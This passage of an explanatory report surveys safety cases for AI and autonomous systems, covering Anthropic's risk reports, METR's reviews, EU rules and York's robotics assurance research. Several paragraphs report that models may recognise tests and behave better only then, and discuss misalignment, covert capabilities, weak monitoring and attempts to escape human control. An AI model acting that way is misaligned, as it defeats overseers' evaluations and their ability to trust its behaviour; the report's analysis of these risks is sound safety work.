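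The third problem is that a general-purpose model may behave better because it is being tested, which a stop-sign detector doesn't do. According to Bengio and colleagues, it has become more common for general-purpose models to distinguish tests from real use. Good results may therefore reflect behaviour that occurs only in tests. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help, just as driving more miles in Phoenix doesn't show how a car brakes on ice. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether the cause was improved training or awareness of being tested.

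Buhl and colleagues suggested that developers might have to rely more on evidence from inside the model or from its training. That evidence would help if researchers could interpret it reliably, but in 2024 even the developers could not.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* offers templates for some of these difficulties, including models that change after release and capabilities that developers discover only after training. Another template covers tasks with no agreed right answer, such as judging bids for a government contract, the paper's case study. For such tasks, the developer can argue that the AI adds no risk compared with the existing process. Robotaxi companies make a similar comparison with human drivers, but they have crash rates for both, whereas nobody may ever have measured how well officials judged the bids.

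### Do developers publish safety cases?

Most published documents are plans, such as the safety frameworks that twelve companies published or updated in 2025, by Bengio and colleagues' count. Anthropic has gone further by publishing arguments about the risk from its actual models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) puts the risk that autonomous actions by its misaligned models would contribute to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend. In an August 2026 report, the company raised its rating for misalignment to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

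The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which is a kind of inability argument. Another is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour generally. Anthropic supports this with evidence about earlier models, adversarially designed training, the training of the current models and their behaviour in tests. It also argues that its list of threats is sufficient, much as York's engineers have to do for their list of hazardous scenarios.

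This section has the main parts of a safety case, including a list of limitations. One is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. That would make tests of both capability and behaviour less reliable, so several claims could be wrong at once. The claims are also hard to combine, because many end in phrases such as "somewhat unlikely" or "likely to be mitigated".

Two other parts of the report show how safety evidence can become unreliable. ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability had saturated, meaning models score too close to the maximum for the tests to show that they lack the ability. Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers meant to catch requests about chemical and biological weapons. Any safety case that relied on those classifiers would have been partly wrong during that time.

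### What did the outside reviewers conclude?

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these reports. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026, though only as a best guess. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

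These judgements are compatible, because a system with a large assurance gap may still be safe. The gap here is likely to grow, because the reason METR found most convincing gets weaker as models become more capable. The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider with only the published report would probably have been too confident.

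Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal report and described the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, but redacted nothing.

METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that the equivalent section of the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and it expected Anthropic to change the public version. These reviews are more useful to outsiders than the published audits of robotaxi companies, because METR says which parts of the argument it found weak.

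METR has also tried assessing companies instead of individual releases. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the agents they use internally. In June, METR (2026) considered regular assessments of this kind more promising than judging each model at its release. Regular assessments would partly address the complaint that AI safety cases start too late, since a company may use a model internally for some time before releasing it.

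Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects that writing safety cases puts researchers in the mindset of arguing that a model is safe, which is close to Leveson's criticism. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development. Greenblatt also expects safety cases to have a fairly small influence on how companies behave, especially the less responsible ones (*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*). If that is right, the outcome depends more on what governments require.

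### What do governments require?

Most risk management for general-purpose AI was still voluntary in early 2026, although Bengio and colleagues report that a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that has signed the code's safety chapter must send the European AI Office a report before releasing a model that could pose systemic risks. The report must justify in detail why those risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. These requirements cover most of what a safety case contains, though the code doesn't use that term. The full report doesn't have to be public.

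Outside auditors could check reports that the public can't read, but they need specific claims to audit. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly verify or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company ran the tests it promised and still be unable to say whether its model is safe.

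## Which gaps named since 2018 have closed?

Specialists in robots and vehicles have been listing what they can't yet show about the safety of their systems for longer than AI companies have. Four of their lists appeared between 2018 and 2026, and six problems recur in them or in related work. None has fully closed, though three have partial answers.

### How researchers drew up the lists

*The State of Solutions for Autonomous Systems Safety* (Alexander, Ashmore and Banks, 2018) gave the first list of gaps, on behalf of a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club. The three worked at the University of York, the British defence laboratory Dstl and the consultancy Frazer-Nash. They imagined a fairly simple system and worked through what its makers would have to show, rather than searching the literature. In their example, a neural network analyses a medical scan and decides whether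 to treat the patient, give the all-clear or ask for another image. Even this system has no safe default, because a repeat scan can delay urgent treatment. The group thought that if engineers couldn't show that such a device was safe, they might have little chance with cars.

Alexander and colleagues sorted the problems into three "difficulty horizons" and suggested who should work on each:

- Some problems were close to a solution, such as checking that the scans a device receives in use resemble the ones it learned from. Developers and regulators could settle these while bringing products to market.
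- For others, nobody knew which approach would work. These included how to test a trained network adequately and how to ensure that a driver is ready to take over. They needed applied research.
- The last group might have no solution. It included systems that keep learning in service, dangers that nobody has thought of, and separately designed systems that meet. These needed basic research, and the group wanted to warn developers not to waste effort on them in the meantime.

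For their 2022 list, Silva Neto and colleagues read 329 assurance references in full. They grouped the future work discussed in 271 of them into 11 themes and added four of their own, including the safety of software libraries and the cost of assurance. Most of the 15 themes concern the learned component, such as its training data, its settings or the ways it can fail. Only one is about the operating environment, and none is devoted to human supervision or to several systems acting together, probably because researchers who write about neural networks tend to suggest more work on them.

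The other two lists came from meetings in 2024. At Dagstuhl in April, 38 people discussed five themes that the organisers had chosen beforehand. In June, Farrell and colleagues gathered 30 people at the Lorentz Center in the Netherlands. Three groups each filled in a blank roadmap by saying what the future should look like, how to get there and which milestones matter, and the organisers merged the results. The Lorentz report came out in 2026 but mostly records opinions from 2024, so neither list reflects the new UN rules on automated driving.

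The lists are also not fully independent. York researchers worked on the first list and attended both 2024 meetings, so some problems may recur partly because the same people keep raising them.

### What has happened to the recurring problems?

Alexander and colleagues knew of no accepted list of the typical errors that neural networks make. Four years later, Silva Neto and colleagues asked for such a list, modelled on the lists of hardware failures in a railway standard. The Dagstuhl participants still had none in 2024. Progress has been slow even in the easiest horizon. Troubitsyna and colleagues report that a system with learned components might need a monitor to detect inputs outside its limits, and that this monitor might also have to use machine learning.

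The problems listed in 2018 did not include defining "safe enough". Thirty specialists called for a definition at a workshop in Dublin in 2022 (Correa-Jullian, Grimstad and colleagues, 2023, *Proceedings of the 4th International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*). The table gives the earliest date for each problem in these sources or in the York paper on decisions.

| Gap | First listed | Best answer now | What is missing | Status and reason |
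|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete description of the operating environment | 2018 | York's SACE guidance, which requires an argument for operation inside and outside the domain | A way to show that the description of an open environment omits nothing important | Partly closed: engineers can do this for controlled places |
| Assurance of decisions | 2022, in the York paper | Hazard analysis with York's method, HAZOP-UML or STPA; proofs and monitors for simple rules | Independent trials of York's method; a way to verify decisions in situations that nobody foresaw | Partly closed: engineers can search for hazardous decisions systematically |
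| Assurance through updates | 2018 | Monitoring in service, and statistics that carry evidence over from the previous version | A quick way to show before release that an update adds no new hazard | Open: monitoring reveals a bad update only after release |
| Several systems acting together | 2018 | STPA and joint trials for machines under one operator | Evidence about machines from different makers | Open: nobody is responsible for the combination |
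| Human oversight | 2018 | Operator training, records of remote help and predictions of how drivers take over | Evidence that people supervise or take over reliably enough | Open: safety cases still rely on assumptions about people |
| Agreed definition of "safe enough" | 2022, in Dublin | "As safe as a competent and careful human driver", in the UN and British rules | A way to measure this, and an equivalent for other machines | Partly closed: governments agree on the words, for road vehicles only |

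The first gap looks smaller than it is because developers can often avoid it. Farrell and colleagues point out that most systems described as "real-world" operate under heavy restrictions, such as a robot that maintains a solar farm behind a fence. Restricting the environment is sensible engineering, but it doesn't help with a city street. The participants at Dagstuhl also complained that industry had no consistent way to specify an operational design domain. In October 2026, *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* described the task as arguing that a system will meet its standards "under all anticipated operating conditions", which leaves out the harder problem of conditions that nobody anticipated.

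Updates remain a problem partly because somebody has to revise the safety case each time. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) says that safety cases for autonomous systems take a lot of resources to create and are difficult to maintain. Software could help by re-evaluating the argument automatically, but safety cases have no standard structure. According to Troubitsyna and colleagues, some researchers treat a safety case as a model that a computer can evaluate, while others treat it as a way for people to communicate. If a system keeps learning in service, its safety argument may stop being valid even if nobody releases an update. Many developers avoid this by freezing the model before release.

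The agreed standard for cars also settles less than its wording suggests. The Dagstuhl participants thought a model of a careful driver might help investigators judge a car after an incident, but doubted that anyone could build a complete one for use before release. They also thought a good average was not enough, because a fleet could kill fewer people overall but more pedestrians, or sometimes drive in a way a court would call negligent in a person. They wanted regulators to ask how uncertain a safety estimate is, since a good central estimate may come with a large chance of a bad result.

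Silva Neto and colleagues called for a detailed process for assuring AI throughout a system's life, and for criteria to judge whether training data are good enough. This gap, which is not in the table, has come closest to closing because ISO/PAS 8800 now gives guidance on both points for road vehicles, although it is still provisional.

In their roadmap for the remaining work, Farrell and colleagues allow up to 10 years for shared case studies, common terms, scoring methods and evidence templates, 10 to 20 years for reusable safety-argument patterns, and more than 20 for broad acceptance by regulators. These estimates seem long, since York has already published such patterns and the UN expects its rules to take effect in 2027. The workshop participants may have meant something more demanding, such as patterns that work across industries. The organisers describe their list of deliverables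 as incomplete and a starting point.

### Did the rejected solutions deserve it?

Alexander and colleagues also listed ideas that they considered invalid or easy to oversell. The most prominent was to prove autonomous cars safe by driving them enough miles on the road. They wrote that many of those miles would be "boring" and that any change to the system would invalidate the evidence. They were right that miles driven on one software release don't prove the next one safe, but their rejection of road miles as evidence now looks too sweeping. Waymo's record is good evidence that its service has caused fewer injuries on city streets than average human drivers would have.

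Second, they criticized the hope that a system's explanations of its decisions could justify trusting it. Explanations can help a developer or an accident investigator, but nobody could read enough of them to judge how the system behaves overall. All three later lists still include the need for more work on explainable systems. That is reasonable as long as nobody treats an explanation of one decision as evidence about the rest.

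The third idea was to assure a machine as we assure people or guide dogs, through training and examinations. A driving test works for people because someone who handles 20 junctions well will probably handle the next one. Neural networks generalise differently, and a change in the input too small to mislead a person can completely alter a network's answer. The driving tests that American regulators are preparing would face the same objection if they were the only requirement.

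### Several systems acting together

Suppose another company's cleaning robots share the York building with the package robots. Both kinds stop and wait when something blocks their way, and both pass every test alone. If a cleaning robot meets a package robot in a narrow corridor, they may wait for each other and block an escape route. Both companies' hazard analyses could miss this, and SACE doesn't cover such interactions.

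Alexander and colleagues compared the problem to flash crashes, in which simple trading programs interact and cause a sudden fall in prices. They considered having a central authority simulate all the systems together. The simulation would have to be accurate and keep up with every software update. The authority would also need a fair way to decide who has to change when two systems clash, because if newcomers always had to adapt, the first company on the market would gain an advantage. The work would grow quickly with the number of models. Ten models of robot make 45 possible pairs, and an update to one model means rechecking nine of those pairs.

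The problem is easier when one organisation controls all the machines, because it can inspect and change each of them. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, reviewed 22 demonstrator projects from York's assurance programme, and three of these dealt with groups of machines:

- SUCCESS studied cooperating construction machines and used STPA to look for possible accidents and their causes.
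- SAFEMUV developed a process for testing how robust a team of inspection drones is, first in simulation, then in a laboratory and then in real operations.
- ASUMI wrote safety requirements for several drones inspecting a mine, tested them in a laboratory and continued the work in Boulby Mine.

These projects show that engineers can extend hazard analysis and testing to a group. Preston and colleagues reviewed them for a different purpose and don't report how safe the groups were.

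The 2026 report by Farrell and colleagues contains little more evidence. Two of its 11 case studies involve several robots working on one job. In one, researchers simulated a warehouse with six robots and monitored the distance between one robot and a person, which tests a single robot more than the group. The other is a French Army challenge in which operators in a vehicle work with robots in the field to advance undetected. The open questions include how to guarantee that a robot will turn back when it loses contact, and how a robot and a drone can disable a trap together. Farrell and colleagues call the evidence so far preliminary.

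One promising approach is to specify what each system assumes about the others and what it guarantees in return. Farrell and colleagues describe this for the parts of a single rover, where engineers can verify each part by whichever technique suits it. Companies might do the same between systems. For example, the maker of the package robot could guarantee that it always leaves 80 centimetres of corridor free, and the maker of the cleaning robot could rely on that. But somebody would have to check after every update that the guarantee still held. The roadmap puts languages for writing such contracts, even between the components of one system, 10 to 20 years away.

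Robotaxis haven't yet provided a real test of this problem, because most vehicles around them have human drivers. Even a very good safety record in that traffic is weak evidence that they would be safe on a street where most cars are robotaxis from competing companies.

### People who supervise or take over

The Dagstuhl participants thought the risk was highest at intermediate levels of automation, where the machine does most of the driving but a person may still have to step in. They complained that policy had been influenced by the common but mistaken assumption that a vehicle becomes riskier as it does more of the driving. The Tempe crash showed how little time a person can have to step in, and someone who has been looking at a phone first has to work out what is happening.

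In 2017, a German government commission recommended that designers make sudden handovers to the driver virtually unnecessary. Robotaxi companies have gone further by removing the driver, although remote staff still advise the cars.

An alternative is to claim that the machine only gives advice. Alexander and colleagues set two conditions for such a claim. The person needs an independent way to check the advice, and if things go wrong after the person overrules it, investigators must not automatically blame them. A doctor who receives only the network's output, without the scan, can't check it independently. Even doctors who have the scan may stop checking once the network has been right for months. The group listed this problem as close to a solution, which now looks optimistic.

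The York review gives the best picture of how researchers have handled the human side. It covered 22 projects from nine sectors, including seven in health and social care and four in the car industry. Preston and colleagues looked for projects that had studied how people, tasks, equipment and organisations affect one another, and judged afterwards where such a study would have helped. They found only one project, ASSIST, that had used a method for understanding this wider "work system". ASSIST prepared an AI system for use in the Welsh Ambulance Service. Its researchers observed and interviewed people at work, then used a six-part model, which included tasks, organisation and physical surroundings, to recommend how the service should use the AI.

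Most of the other projects had a narrower focus. SafeSCAD trained a neural network to predict how a driver would take over from a car, including the driver's reaction time. Its report called the framework "human-centred", but Preston and colleagues disagreed because it covered only the driver and the machine. A car could still use the prediction to warn a slow driver earlier, but not when the hazard appears only two seconds ahead.

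The count of one may be slightly low. The review's own table describes another project, on managing medication, as focused on the clinical system rather than the technology, and lists three others that used STPA, which can include people and organisations. Preston and colleagues don't show that any project missed a particular hazard. They also plan to develop a human-centred assurance framework, which gives them an interest in finding that one is needed. But they were criticising work that their own university had funded, and their result is consistent with the view of Correa-Jullian and colleagues that designers often overlook the role of human operators.

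Supervising several machines at once creates different problems. Preston and colleagues give the example of people on shore who each supervise several autonomous ships and may lose their seafaring skills, fail to notice what is happening on one ship, or be overloaded when two ships need help at once. A safety case that relies on these people would need evidence about each of these risks. Correa-Jullian and colleagues warn that even well-trained safety drivers can act unpredictably and be unable to explain why afterwards, much like a neural network. Yet analysts sometimes model a person as a simple component that receives an input and produces an output.

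Engineers can avoid relying on a person, but then the machine has to do more. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) examines robots for railways, nuclear sites and underwater work. The nuclear robot's assurance case must specify how the robot deals with failures without human intervention. This makes sense where radiation keeps people away, but engineers must then once again show that the robot's own decisions are safe.

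Some new driving systems let people tell the car what to do in ordinary language. They use vision-language-action (VLA) models, which combine these instructions with camera images. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* warns that the instructions create hazards different from those of earlier systems. For instance, a passenger might ask the car to turn into a closed road. The paper proposes a safety case that covers such instructions and tries it on one system, SimLingo.
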